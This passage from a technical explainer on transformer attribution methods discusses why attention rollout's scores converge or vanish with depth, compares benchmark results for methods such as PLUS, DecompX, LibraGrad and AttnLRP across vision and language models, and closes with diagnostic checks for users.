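| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.093 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.075 | 0.36 |
| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.0022 | 0.065 |

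The two 12-layer models are far from the 0.00024 that uniform attention would give, so they converge much more slowly than the tabular ones. In DINOv2-B, two rows can still differ by 7.5% of the total, while an average patch holds about 0.4%. In DINOv2-L, which has twice as many layers, the largest difference is 0.22% of the total. These figures appear to cover only the patch rows, because Rola's main tests leave out the CLS token and the registers, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no patch. They also describe rollouts averaged over many images, and averaging cannot raise κ. A single image's CLS row may therefore be more distinctive than a reader would infer from these figures.

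The bounds are 5 to 30 times too large, although the estimate for each layer is almost always exact. Rola proves that the estimate is exact if, in the pair of tokens whose attention rows differ most, each token attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. If several pairs tie, only one has to satisfy this. Two tokens that attend only to each other violate the condition. Their attention rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so κ is 1, but after averaging with the identity both rows are (0.5, 0.5) and κ is 0. Among DINOv2's patches, the condition held for 24,566 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer. The excess must therefore come from multiplying the layers' coefficients and from averaging over images. A small bound proves that the rows have converged, but they may also have converged when the bound is large.

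DINOv2-L's patch vectors remain distinct enough to support segmentation and depth estimation, which need a different answer at each position. Taken literally, the rollout result would mean that the patches end up nearly interchangeable. Rola calls this "a collapse that does not happen" and attributes the mismatch to the parts of the network that rollout omits and to rollout's equal split between attention and identity.

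Part of the discrepancy arises because rollout treats addition as averaging. Suppose that two patches have the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), and that attention adds (10, 10) to both. They become (13, 11) and (11, 13). Their difference is still (2, −2), and later layers can use it. Rollout, however, counts half of each patch's content as shared and halves the difference between their rows. After 24 such layers, the rows are almost equal even if the network has kept the patches distinct.

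### What keeps real transformers from collapsing

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) prove in *Attention is not all you need* that a transformer's token vectors would all converge to the same vector if it consisted only of attention, without skip connections (also called residual connections) or feed-forward layers (MLPs). If r is the size of the remaining differences between tokens, one layer reduces it to at most a constant times r³. With a constant of 1, a difference of 0.5 shrinks to at most 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and about 0.000000007 after three.

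This is much faster than the convergence of an ordinary product of fixed matrices, because the attention matrices change as the tokens become more alike. The tokens' queries become more similar, which makes their attention rows more similar, so the next layer mixes the tokens even more thoroughly. The proof guarantees collapse only if the weights and the initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues saw collapse more widely in experiments. When they removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the vectors in all three models rapidly became nearly identical.

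Skip connections prevent this by giving each token's vector a route around every attention layer. Dong and colleagues show that, with these connections, there are infinitely many weight settings for which the differences between tokens never shrink at any depth. MLPs apply a non-linear function to each token separately, which can enlarge small differences and so slow the convergence. In the experiments, MLPs did not seem to help once the skip connections were gone, but Dong and colleagues caution that removing the connections gave the MLPs inputs unlike those they were trained on. Layer normalisation does not stop the collapse in their analysis.

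Rollout leaves out the MLPs. Although it includes the skip connection, nearly all of its total over 12 layers comes from routes with two or more attention steps.

Dong and colleagues tested how useful routes of different lengths are in three small transformers trained to memorise labels, sort letters, and find the points on the outer boundary of a set. After training, they made predictions using only random samples of routes. Routes with one attention step reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long routes did little better than guessing. These were toy models, and a route may contribute more in combination than alone. But if larger models behave similarly, attention rollout gives most of its weight to routes that contribute little to the output.

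Whether the rows must converge as depth grows without limit depends on how much weight attention gets in each layer. If attention supplies half of every layer, the weight of the path that stays at the same token falls to zero. If it supplies a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, that weight levels off at about 0.29, so each row keeps some weight on its own token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) similarly concludes that, for causal transformers under certain boundedness assumptions, the total amount of mixing determines whether collapse happens. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, adapting the residual weight to each layer reduced the average discrepancy between rollout and the measured influence of the input tokens by about 85% compared with using a fixed weight.

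## Does the problem get worse in larger models?

The available measurements don't show that vanishing attributions get worse with model size. In one benchmark, however, attention rollout, whose total can't vanish, ranks patches little better than chance on most of the larger vision transformers. Greater depth is a plausible reason, but larger models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways too.

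### What changes in a larger model

A larger model makes the product longer only if it has more layers. If every row sum in every layer's map has the same value, doubling the number of layers squares the row sums of the product. If that value is one, the product's row sums stay at one, but its rows grow more alike, as they did in the deeper tabular and DINOv2 models.

All other properties affect the product only by changing the size or the entries of each layer map. The table compares the two ImageNet classifiers that Mehri and colleagues used in *SkipPLUS*.

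| Property | ViT Base | EVA Large | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | One more factor per layer |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 768 | 1,024 | None directly |
| Heads per layer | 12 | 16 | None on the row sums of averaged attention |
| Patch size | 8 pixels | 14 pixels | Changes the number of patches |
| Patches per image | 784 | 196 or 576 | More patches mean a smaller average score |
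| Pretraining | ImageNet | Image-text reconstruction | Can change any entry |

EVA Large has two possible patch counts because the model library timm offers it for images of 196 and 336 pixels. With either count, the model with more layers has fewer patches.

If rows sum to one, going from 196 patches to 784 cuts the average score to about a quarter, whatever the depth. Low-precision rounding and fixed colour scales then cause more problems, although the total score is unchanged. If a method doesn't normalise its rows, adding patches could make the vanishing better or worse, because each row gains entries and its sum rises unless the entries shrink in proportion.

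Averaging over more heads can dilute a strong weight from a single head. If one head gives a patch a weight of 0.9 and the others give it zero, the average is 0.075 with 12 heads and 0.056 with 16. Software that takes the smallest weight across heads, as PnPXAI does by default, is more sensitive to the number of heads, because an extra head can lower the minimum but never raise it.

Width matters for ALTI because it affects which contributions the ReLU removes. If the numbers in the output vector and in one patch's contribution are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the contribution's numbers are typically a tenth as large, then subtracting the contribution makes the output slightly longer on average. As the number of dimensions grows, this average increase grows faster than the random variation, so the ReLU would keep about 13% of such contributions with 768 dimensions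 and about 10% with 1,024. By this simplified calculation, width should make ALTI slightly worse on EVA Large, yet that is the model where ALTI works.

### Why ViT Base and EVA Large can't settle the question

ALTI's maps vanish on the smaller model, ViT Base, while GlobEnc's vanish on the larger one, EVA Large. A large number of patches could explain ALTI's failure and a large number of layers GlobEnc's, but with only one model of each size, pretraining or any other difference in the table would explain the results equally well.

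FlexiViT, a vision transformer trained to accept many patch sizes, would allow a cleaner test. Running ALTI on it first with large patches and then with small ones would change the number of tokens but keep the same layers, heads and learned weights. If the maps emptied only with small patches, the number of tokens would probably be the cause.

### Attention rollout on seven vision transformers

The best available comparison across models covers attention rollout, not ALTI or GlobEnc. *LibraGrad* (Mehri et al.) reports how often each model kept its original prediction during the deletion test. The deletion score is 100 minus the average percentage of predictions kept, so higher is better. On ViT Large, for example, the model kept its prediction an average of 68.6% of the time when patches were removed in rollout's order (a score of 31.4) and 70.5% of the time when they were removed in random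 order (a score of 29.5).

| Model | Layers | Random order | Raw attention | Attention rollout | Rollout's lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA2 Small | 12 | 21.2 | 50.8 | 41.1 | 19.9 |
| ViT Base | 12 | 26.5 | 44.6 | 35.4 | 8.9 |
| ViT Large | 24 | 29.5 | 39.1 | 31.4 | 1.9 |
| BEiT2 Large | 24 | 18.3 | 29.5 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| FlexiViT Large | 24 | 19.2 | 41.7 | 23.2 | 4.0 |
| CLIP Huge | 32 | 28.0 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 13.3 |
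| DeiT3 Huge | 32 | 29.0 | 52.0 | 31.2 | 2.2 |

Rollout has a larger lead on both 12-layer models than on any of the 24-layer models, as we would expect if depth hurt rollout. The lead also falls more from ViT Base to ViT Large than it varies between datasets. On ViT Base, it ranged from 6.4 to 9.8 points across four datasets, including ones of X-rays and pet photographs.

CLIP Huge doesn't fit this pattern, because rollout leads by 13.3 points even though the model has 32 layers. In DeiT3 Huge, which is equally deep, the lead is only 2.2 points. The two 12-layer models also differ by 11 points, which is more than the 7-point drop from ViT Base to ViT Large. Something other than the number of maps multiplied must have a large effect. Width is one candidate, since EVA2 Small's vectors are half as wide as ViT Base's, and training is another.

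Comparing models in the ViT family can partly separate these factors, because ViT Tiny, Small and Base all have 12 layers. They differ only in width and number of heads, so a difference in rollout's score between them can't come from multiplying more layer maps. From Base to Large, depth, width and number of heads all change.

Several other methods also did worse on ViT Large. The table shows their leads over a random order.

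| Method | Lead on ViT Base | Lead on ViT Large |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| Raw attention | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| GenAtt | 31.7 | 22.3 |
| HiResCAM | 18.9 | −3.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| AttnLRP | 12.0 | 12.3 |

Rollout lost about four-fifths of its lead, raw attention about half and GenAtt about a third. HiResCAM did worst, falling below the random order, although it uses the gradients and activations of a single layer and multiplies no layer maps. A method can therefore fail on a larger model for reasons unrelated to rollout. AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through the network by fixed rules, kept its lead, so not every method declined.

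### Worse than random, but not empty

Rollout looks even worse on a second measure in *LibraGrad*, which averages the results of deleting patches from the highest score to the lowest and from the lowest to the highest. When the lowest-scored patches go first, a good map should leave the prediction intact for as long as possible. A random ranking scores about 50. Rollout scored 49.9 on ViT Large, 48.0 on FlexiViT Large, 47.8 on DeiT3 Huge and 47.7 on BEiT2 Large. It did clearly better than chance only on EVA2 Small (59.9) and CLIP Huge (58.0).

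Rollout's total can't vanish, so these low scores must have another cause. Raw attention scored between 53.3 and 65.2 on the four models where rollout fell below 50. The attention weights therefore contained a better ranking, and combining them with other layers' weights probably made the ranking worse. A sink on a background patch could do this, because rollout would keep moving weight towards a patch that the model doesn't need. This is a guess, since Mehri and colleagues don't report where the highest scores fell.

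### Can deletion scores compare different models?

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) argues that these scores can't be compared between models, because one model may lose confidence faster than another when patches are removed, even if their attribution maps are equally good. Part of the objection concerns calibration, or how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. This matters less for the scores above, which count only whether the top class stays the same. But a model that is robust to missing patches will keep its prediction in almost any order of removal, which narrows the gaps between methods. Subtracting the random score doesn't fully correct for this.

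Their alternative is to divide each image into 16 regions, delete one at a time rather than in a long sequence, and record how far the model's raw score for the correct class drops. The attribution method does well if its totals for the regions rank them in the same order as those drops. Before the test, they fine-tune each model on a training set in which half the images have a missing region, so that a gap in the image is no longer unusual.

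On this measure, attribution quality fell with depth across four ResNets (convolutional networks) with 18 to 152 layers. It also fell for almost all methods when the researchers widened a 50-layer ResNet. These networks have no attention, so rollout was not involved. Greater depth and width can therefore lower attribution quality even without multiplying layer maps, and some of rollout's decline from ViT Base to ViT Large may have the same cause.

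Hesse and colleagues tested rollout only on a ViT Base with 16-pixel patches, where it ranked in the middle. Applying their test to ViT Tiny, Small, Base and Large would give a fairer comparison across sizes than deletion scores do. But like deletion scores, their test depends only on the order of rollout's attributions, so it would not show whether the attributions had vanished.

### Deep language models and long texts

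Language models complicate the question further because the number of tokens depends on the text as well as the model. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* tested rollout on the 32-layer Llama 3.1-8B, using 350 questions whose answers appeared word for word in an accompanying passage. A good attribution map should give its highest scores to the words of the answer. The paper measures this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

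| Method | Finding the answer | Effect of deletion on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |

The last column compares deleting the least important tokens first with deleting the most important first. A higher value means the method better predicted which deletions would change the model's answer. Rollout was poor at finding the answer, but it predicted the effect of deletions slightly better than AtMan, which weakens attention to individual tokens and observes the result. Rollout's maps therefore still contained some information about what the model used.

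The paper offers three possible reasons for rollout's poor results. Information from distant tokens may weaken as it passes through the network, the tokens' vectors may become too similar, and softmax may spread attention more thinly as the text gets longer. The first two could worsen with depth, while the third depends on length. The experiment doesn't show which is responsible, because it uses a single model and reports averages over passages of different lengths. The passages were also short, at 169 tokens on average, so the results are weak evidence about long documents.

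Earlier evidence comes closer to isolating the effect of depth. Liang and colleagues multiplied attention maps from Qwen2-1.5B and found that products of three layers identified the source text far more reliably than full rollout did. Both methods used the same model, so width, training and text length can't explain the difference. But the comparison only varied how many layers were multiplied within one model, so it doesn't directly test whether rollout gets worse in models with more layers.

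Tiny scores alone needn't be a problem in a deep language model. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* proposes MACS, a method that also multiplies across layers, but separately for each input token. In every layer, it takes the largest weight that any head gives the token, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2. Leaving aside a small correction for text already generated, a token that receives no attention scores 0.2³² after 32 layers, or about 4 × 10⁻²³. A token with a weight of 0.05 in every layer scores about 340 times as much, or about 10⁻²⁰. The multiplication therefore widens the ratio between the two scores while making both tiny. Despite such small scores, MACS found the answers best of all the methods tested, with a score of 0.601.

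## What avoids the problem, and at what cost?

The simplest remedy for vanishing attributions is to add up several products of different lengths, because the short ones shrink little. But this makes the early layers count for less, although rollout was meant to trace how they mix information. Other methods avoid multiplying layer maps, but they need more computation or special rules for each part of the network, and some still produce poor maps.

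### Adding maps from several starting layers

Mehri and colleagues call their remedy PLUS (Progressive Layer Unification Through Summation). It runs an attribution method on the whole network, then on the network without its first layer, then without its first two, and so on, and adds up the maps. Each shortened network starts from the token vectors that the full network computed at that point. With E(s) for the map that starts at layer s, and L layers in total:

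PLUS = E(1) + E(2) + … + E(L)

SkipPLUS = E(m + 1) + … + E(L), where m is L/2, rounded up

In a 12-layer model, SkipPLUS adds six maps, which start at layers 7 to 12. (The published text by Mehri and colleagues speaks of skipping the first m − 1 layers, but the formula skips m.)

For a rollout-based method on a four-layer network, the sum is

PLUS = M(4) + M(4)M(3) + M(4)M(3)M(2) + M(4)M(3)M(2)M(1)

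Rollout keeps only the last term, SkipPLUS keeps the first two, and PLUS adds all four. Suppose that every row of every layer map sums to 0.1. The four terms then have totals of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, so PLUS has a total of 0.1111 where rollout has 0.0001. But 90% of the PLUS total comes from M(4), so the explanation mostly reflects the last layer. If the rows sum to one instead, all four terms have the same total.

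A sum also protects against exact zeros, because a patch scores zero only if it scores zero in every term. In the three-token example of how zeros pass through a product, the second layer's CLS row was (0.7, 0.3, 0) and the CLS row of the product was (0.82, 0, 0.18). PLUS adds them:

(0.7, 0.3, 0) + (0.82, 0, 0.18) = (1.52, 0.3, 0.18)

PLUS moves patch 1 from zero to the top of the ranking. This is an improvement if the first layer's ReLU wrongly removed patch 1's contribution to its own position. If the removal was correct, the content at that position came from patch 2, and PLUS ranks the wrong patch first.

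For rollout-based methods, the sum takes almost no extra computation. A program can take the CLS row of the last layer map, multiply it by the map below, and continue down to the first layer. Every intermediate result is one of the terms that PLUS needs. DecompX has no layer maps, so it has to run again from each starting layer. In a 12-layer model, a single run takes 12 layers of computation, while PLUS takes 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 and SkipPLUS takes 21.

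Researchers were using summing before the approach had its name. Mehri and colleagues point out that GradSAM (2021) is GenAtt with a sum in place of rollout, and that AttCAT (2022) sums the product of each token's vector, its gradient and the attention it receives.

### How much does summing help?

In *SkipPLUS*, both variants improved ALTI, GlobEnc and DecompX on all measures. The final comparison used the best version of each method, which was SkipPLUS for ALTI and DecompX, and PLUS for GlobEnc. DecompX with SkipPLUS came first except in the insertion tests on EVA Large, where AttCAT did best and DecompX stayed close. This exception is weak evidence against summing, since AttCAT is also a sum. Insertion tests also separate methods poorly, because vision transformers can recognise an image from a random selection of its patches, so even a random ranking scores well.

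The charts do not give the size of these gains, but figures in *LibraGrad* allow an estimate for a related method. Mehri and colleagues tested input × gradient, which multiplies each number in a token's vector by its gradient. They applied it from the first layer only and also summed it over all starting layers. The summed version, FullGrad+, also includes the contributions of the network's bias terms. The table gives average deletion scores over seven vision transformers, with and without the LibraGrad correction of the gradients. A random order scores 25.4.

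| Method | Ordinary gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, from the first layer | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| FullGrad+, summed over all starting layers | 40.6 | 64.2 |

Summing added about 10 points with ordinary gradients and 19 with corrected ones. The bias terms probably explain little of this, since leaving them out of the corrected FullGrad+ lowered its score by only 0.2 points on EVA2 Small, the only model tested. Neither method multiplies layer maps, and the gain is larger once the correction has removed the vanishing that layer normalisation causes. So summing must help for some reason other than preventing vanishing, as its benefit to DecompX already suggested.

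To choose where to start the sum, Mehri and colleagues dropped starting layers two at a time for DecompX and input × gradient. Starting at the first layer or the middle one always scored near the best. Starting later also shifted the balance between deletion and insertion scores, so no single starting point was best on every measure. The sweep used the same three classifiers as the final comparison, which may make the middle layer look a little better than it would on new models. They recommend adding PLUS or SkipPLUS to other methods "without thorough evaluations", because doing so rarely did much harm. Three image classifiers seem limited evidence for that advice, given how differently ALTI and GlobEnc behaved on two of them.

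### What the sum leaves out

In PLUS, the last layer's map enters every product and the first layer's map enters only one. Mehri and colleagues intend this imbalance. They reject LayerCAM's approach, which rescales the layers of a convolutional network to contribute more equally, because DecompX maps that start in the early layers look noisy. They say preliminary measurements support this choice but do not report them.

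SkipPLUS goes further and ignores the lower half of the network. If the second layer moves content from patch 1 to the position of patch 2, and the CLS token attends to that position in the tenth layer, SkipPLUS credits patch 2, whereas rollout would trace the content back to patch 1. SkipPLUS therefore assumes that each position still represents its own patch halfway through the network. In their appendix, Mehri and colleagues criticise an older method for making the same assumption, because every attention step mixes the tokens.

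They reply with evidence from the deletion test, which removes patches from the original image, not vectors from the middle of the network. If the positions had lost their connection with the patches, removing the top-ranked patches would do no more damage than removing random ones. The good scores suggest that in these three classifiers, most positions still carry much of the information from their own patch halfway through the network.

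But the scores are averages over thousands of images, and a map that highlights some wrong patches can still score higher than a noisier one. The assumption also seems to fail in other models, such as Abnar and Zuidema's small text model, where most of the connection between raw attention and word importance disappeared after the first layer. DecompX can compute attributions between any two layers, so running it from the input to the middle layer would test the assumption directly by showing how much of each position's vector comes from its own patch.

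### Replacing multiplication with the narrowest link

Attention flow keeps the tokens and the attention weights but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. *Explaining RhythmFormer* describes a patch's score as the maximum flow that the pipes can carry from that patch to the output. Long routes therefore don't fade as they do in rollout. A route of 12 links with a weight of 0.1 each can carry 0.1, whereas rollout would give it 10⁻¹².

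In the three-token example from the original rollout rule, patch 2 has three routes to the CLS token. Their first-layer weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, and their second-layer weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The smaller weights on each route are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so patch 2 scores 0.7. Patch 1 scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. Rollout ranked the patches in the same order, with 0.34 for patch 2 and 0.25 for patch 1. In deeper networks, routes share links with limited capacity, so the program has to solve an optimisation problem instead of adding up the smallest weights.

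The maximum-flow method takes a lot of computation. A 12-layer ViT with 197 tokens has 12 × 197² = 465,708 links, and each of the 196 patches needs its own maximum-flow calculation. Rollout handles all patches together in one series of matrix multiplications. The RhythmFormer study used only 64 positions and six attention layers.

Flow can also lose the ranking of patches where rollout keeps it. Suppose the CLS token's weights in the second layer are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. They sum to 1, so no patch can score more than 1. If every position took 50% of its content from patch 1 and 40% from patch 2, either patch could fill all three second-layer connections. Both would therefore score 1, although patch 1 supplied more to every position. Rollout would give them 0.5 and 0.4.

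In *Explaining RhythmFormer*, both flow and rollout restored almost all the connections that the network had switched off. A third method, Beyond Intuition, did better: a median of 83% of its attribution fell on skin, where the pulse is visible, compared with 57% for rollout. It rescales each token's column in the rollout by how much the value matrices lengthen or shorten that token's vector, then multiplies the result by gradients from the last layer. However, the rescaled rows no longer sum to one, so this method's total attribution could also shrink in a much deeper network than RhythmFormer.

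### Carrying vectors instead of scores

DecompX skips the step in which GlobEnc and ALTI reduce vectors to single numbers. At every position, it keeps a separate vector for each input token and passes these vectors through attention, normalisation and the feed-forward part, the last of which GlobEnc leaves out. Because the feed-forward part's activation function is not linear, DecompX has to approximate how to divide its output among the input tokens. The final CLS vector is the sum of its per-token vectors, apart from bias terms, and the explanation is each vector's share of the class score.

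This preserves the cancellation that GlobEnc ignores, because two opposite vectors still add up to nothing in any later linear step.

DecompX needs much more memory. In ViT Base with 8-pixel patches, an ordinary layer holds 785 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 0.6 million numbers. DecompX holds 785 such vectors at each of the 785 positions, or 473 million numbers, which take up about 1.9 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format.

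DecompX doesn't use layer maps, so it cannot fail in the way Mehri and colleagues describe, but its explanations are still not good. In *LibraGrad*, its deletion score on ViT Base was 37.8, barely above attention rollout's 35.4. If noise from the early layers is the reason, that noise could also degrade a rollout-based map, whether or not its attributions vanish.

### Correcting the backward pass

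Tracing contributions with gradients takes less computation, since one backward pass covers all tokens. LibraGrad requires the contributions of the inputs and bias terms to add up to the network's output. Ordinary gradients violate this requirement in two opposite ways. For a product such as x × x at x = 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so the contribution (gradient times input) is 6 × 3 = 18, twice the output. For layer normalisation, the contributions add up to almost zero.

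Mehri and colleagues repair both without changing the network's predictions. They halve the gradient where two branches multiply each other, and they treat the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant. For the input (3, −3), the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 3 and the first output is 1. With the standard deviation held constant, the two inputs contribute 0.5 each, which adds up to that output. They also hold the attention weights constant, so the gradient passes only through the value vectors.

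The correction for layer normalisation matters most. On EVA2 Small, the corrected FullGrad+ had a deletion score of 71.7. Leaving out only this correction reduced the score to 49.9, close to the 48.0 with no corrections. Leaving out only the attention correction reduced it to 65.2.

With these constants, input × gradient does nearly the same calculation as DecompX, but backwards and for all tokens at once. Consistent with this, the two methods score within 1.6 points of each other on seven of eight models, including ViT Base. The exception is EVA2 Small, whose feed-forward layers multiply two branches together. There, corrected input × gradient leads DecompX by 64.1 to 46.8. For most of these models, the heavy memory use of DecompX therefore seems to bring little benefit.

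The next table averages the scores in *LibraGrad* over the six models with a CLS token.

| Method | Deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 24.2 | 39.2 |
| Attention rollout | 31.3 | 42.6 |
| DecompX | 40.4 | 55.6 |
| AttnLRP | 42.0 | 52.8 |
| Raw attention | 42.6 | 48.0 |
| GenAtt | 48.7 | 56.4 |
| GenAtt with corrected gradients | 51.5 | 64.0 |
| FullGrad+ with corrected gradients | 62.6 | 70.6 |

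The team's own method wins clearly, but the main comparison includes DecompX without SkipPLUS, so it does not test the earlier winner.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. The method starts with the output score, called relevance, and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. It is designed to keep the total the same at every layer, so that it cannot fade with depth. A linear step divides the relevance in proportion to what each input supplied. A product of attention weights and values gives half to each, whereas LibraGrad sends everything through the values. Layer normalisation passes the relevance on unchanged, because the standard linear approximation would lose more than 99% of it. However, the softmax rule lets a bias term absorb part of the relevance, so the input tokens do not always receive the whole total.

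Achtibat and colleagues score methods by the gap between two curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and one for removing the most relevant first. On ViT Base with 16-pixel patches, AttnLRP scored 6.19, gradient-weighted rollout (the GenAtt method) 2.60 and attention rollout 1.31. On the language model Llama 2, tested on Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, gradient-weighted rollout 9.79 and attention rollout −3.49, well below the −0.07 for a random order.

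These results conflict with *LibraGrad*, where GenAtt beat AttnLRP on ViT Base by 58.2 to 38.5. The tests measure different things, and AttnLRP may also have run with different settings. On vision transformers, AttnLRP needs an additional rule, the γ-rule, to suppress noise. When Achtibat and colleagues added that rule to an older variant of relevance propagation, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, so most of AttnLRP's advantage on images comes from the γ-rule and not from its new treatment of attention. AttnLRP takes little more computation than one backward pass, but Achtibat and colleagues concede that tuning γ remains crucial.

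### Reading the final vectors

NormXLogit skips the layers entirely. Abbasi and colleagues take the final vector of every token, not just the CLS token, and feed it to the classifier. The score of token i is the classifier's raw score for the predicted class, multiplied by the length of the token's vector at the input:

score(i) = length of input vector i × class score of final vector i

The method needs only one forward pass and involves no product that could shrink. However, it assumes that each position represents its own token after the last layer, which is a stronger version of the assumption behind SkipPLUS. Abbasi and colleagues defend this assumption with earlier findings that tokens mostly preserve their own content in the attention block.

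NormXLogit's results on BERT are mixed. In three classification tasks, removing the words it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.42, 0.56 and 0.40 on average, less than the 0.57, 0.59 and 0.46 for DecompX. NormXLogit did better than DecompX on a task that rates how similar two sentences are. It would face another difficulty on an image classifier, because training teaches the classifier to read CLS vectors, not patch vectors.

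### Choosing layers and handling newer architectures

*FocusViT* (2026) uses a faithfulness criterion on validation data to decide which layers to skip, so it adapts to each model, unlike SkipPLUS, which always starts halfway. It also weights attention by gradients and gives each head its own weight. The paper claims better faithfulness and sparser maps than existing methods. But judging the result by faithfulness favours the method, because its layers were chosen by a faithfulness score. Mehri and colleagues excluded black-box methods from *SkipPLUS* for much the same reason, since a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

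Many newer vision transformers compute attention inside local windows or merge patches between layers, so the layer maps no longer fit together. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) calls rollout undefined for windowed attention. The RhythmFormer study handled changes in resolution by averaging all its maps down to the coarsest resolution, which loses detail. HiLRP instead breaks these networks into four basic operations and gives each a rule that preserves the total relevance.

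Nishankar and colleagues also found a failure that resembles vanishing attributions. When they applied AttnLRP to five such networks, using ordinary gradients where it had no rule, the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. A map whose scores add up to zero can still have a clear maximum, so the maps still located the object well and the error did not show in the pictures or the localisation scores.

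On EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form, HiLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper also reports that a fixed blob in the middle of the picture does almost perfectly on this test when the dataset has large, centred objects. Preserving the total rules out only one kind of error and doesn't prove that an explanation is good, since a method could preserve the total by giving all of it to one arbitrary patch.

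### Checks that a user can run

A single loop gives users of rollout-based methods nearly everything they need. It starts with the CLS row of the last layer's map and multiplies it by each earlier layer's map in turn, through the first layer. After each step, the loop records the row's total, the CLS token's share of that total and the fraction of patches at exactly zero. It also saves the row, because PLUS adds up these rows.

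| Check | Warning sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Row sums in each layer | The total falls at almost every step | Normalise the rows, or use PLUS |
| Exact zeros | Many patches reach zero at one layer | Repeat with 64-bit numbers, then replace the ReLU's zeros with a tiny positive value |
| CLS token's share | Close to 100% | Leave out the CLS token and rescale the patches |
| Later starting layers | The ranking changes sharply when a lower layer enters | Compare both rankings in a deletion test |

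The ratio between successive totals shows how much of the score each layer kept. Printing the smallest and largest row sums also helps, since row sums can differ without changing the total. For maps with negative entries, the loop should also record the sum of absolute values, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

Zeros that disappear when the layer maps are multiplied in 64-bit precision came from underflow. If zeros remain, the diagonals of the maps show whether a ReLU or a discard threshold has removed the route through the patch's own position.

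Comparing starting layers shows whether a fading map has lost anything. If the rankings from layers 1 and 7 agree, the lower layers have changed only the scale, and stretching the colours is enough. If they disagree, the deletion test should include a random order as a baseline, and the starting layer should be chosen on different images from those used in the final evaluation. The chosen starting layer is valid only for the model tested.
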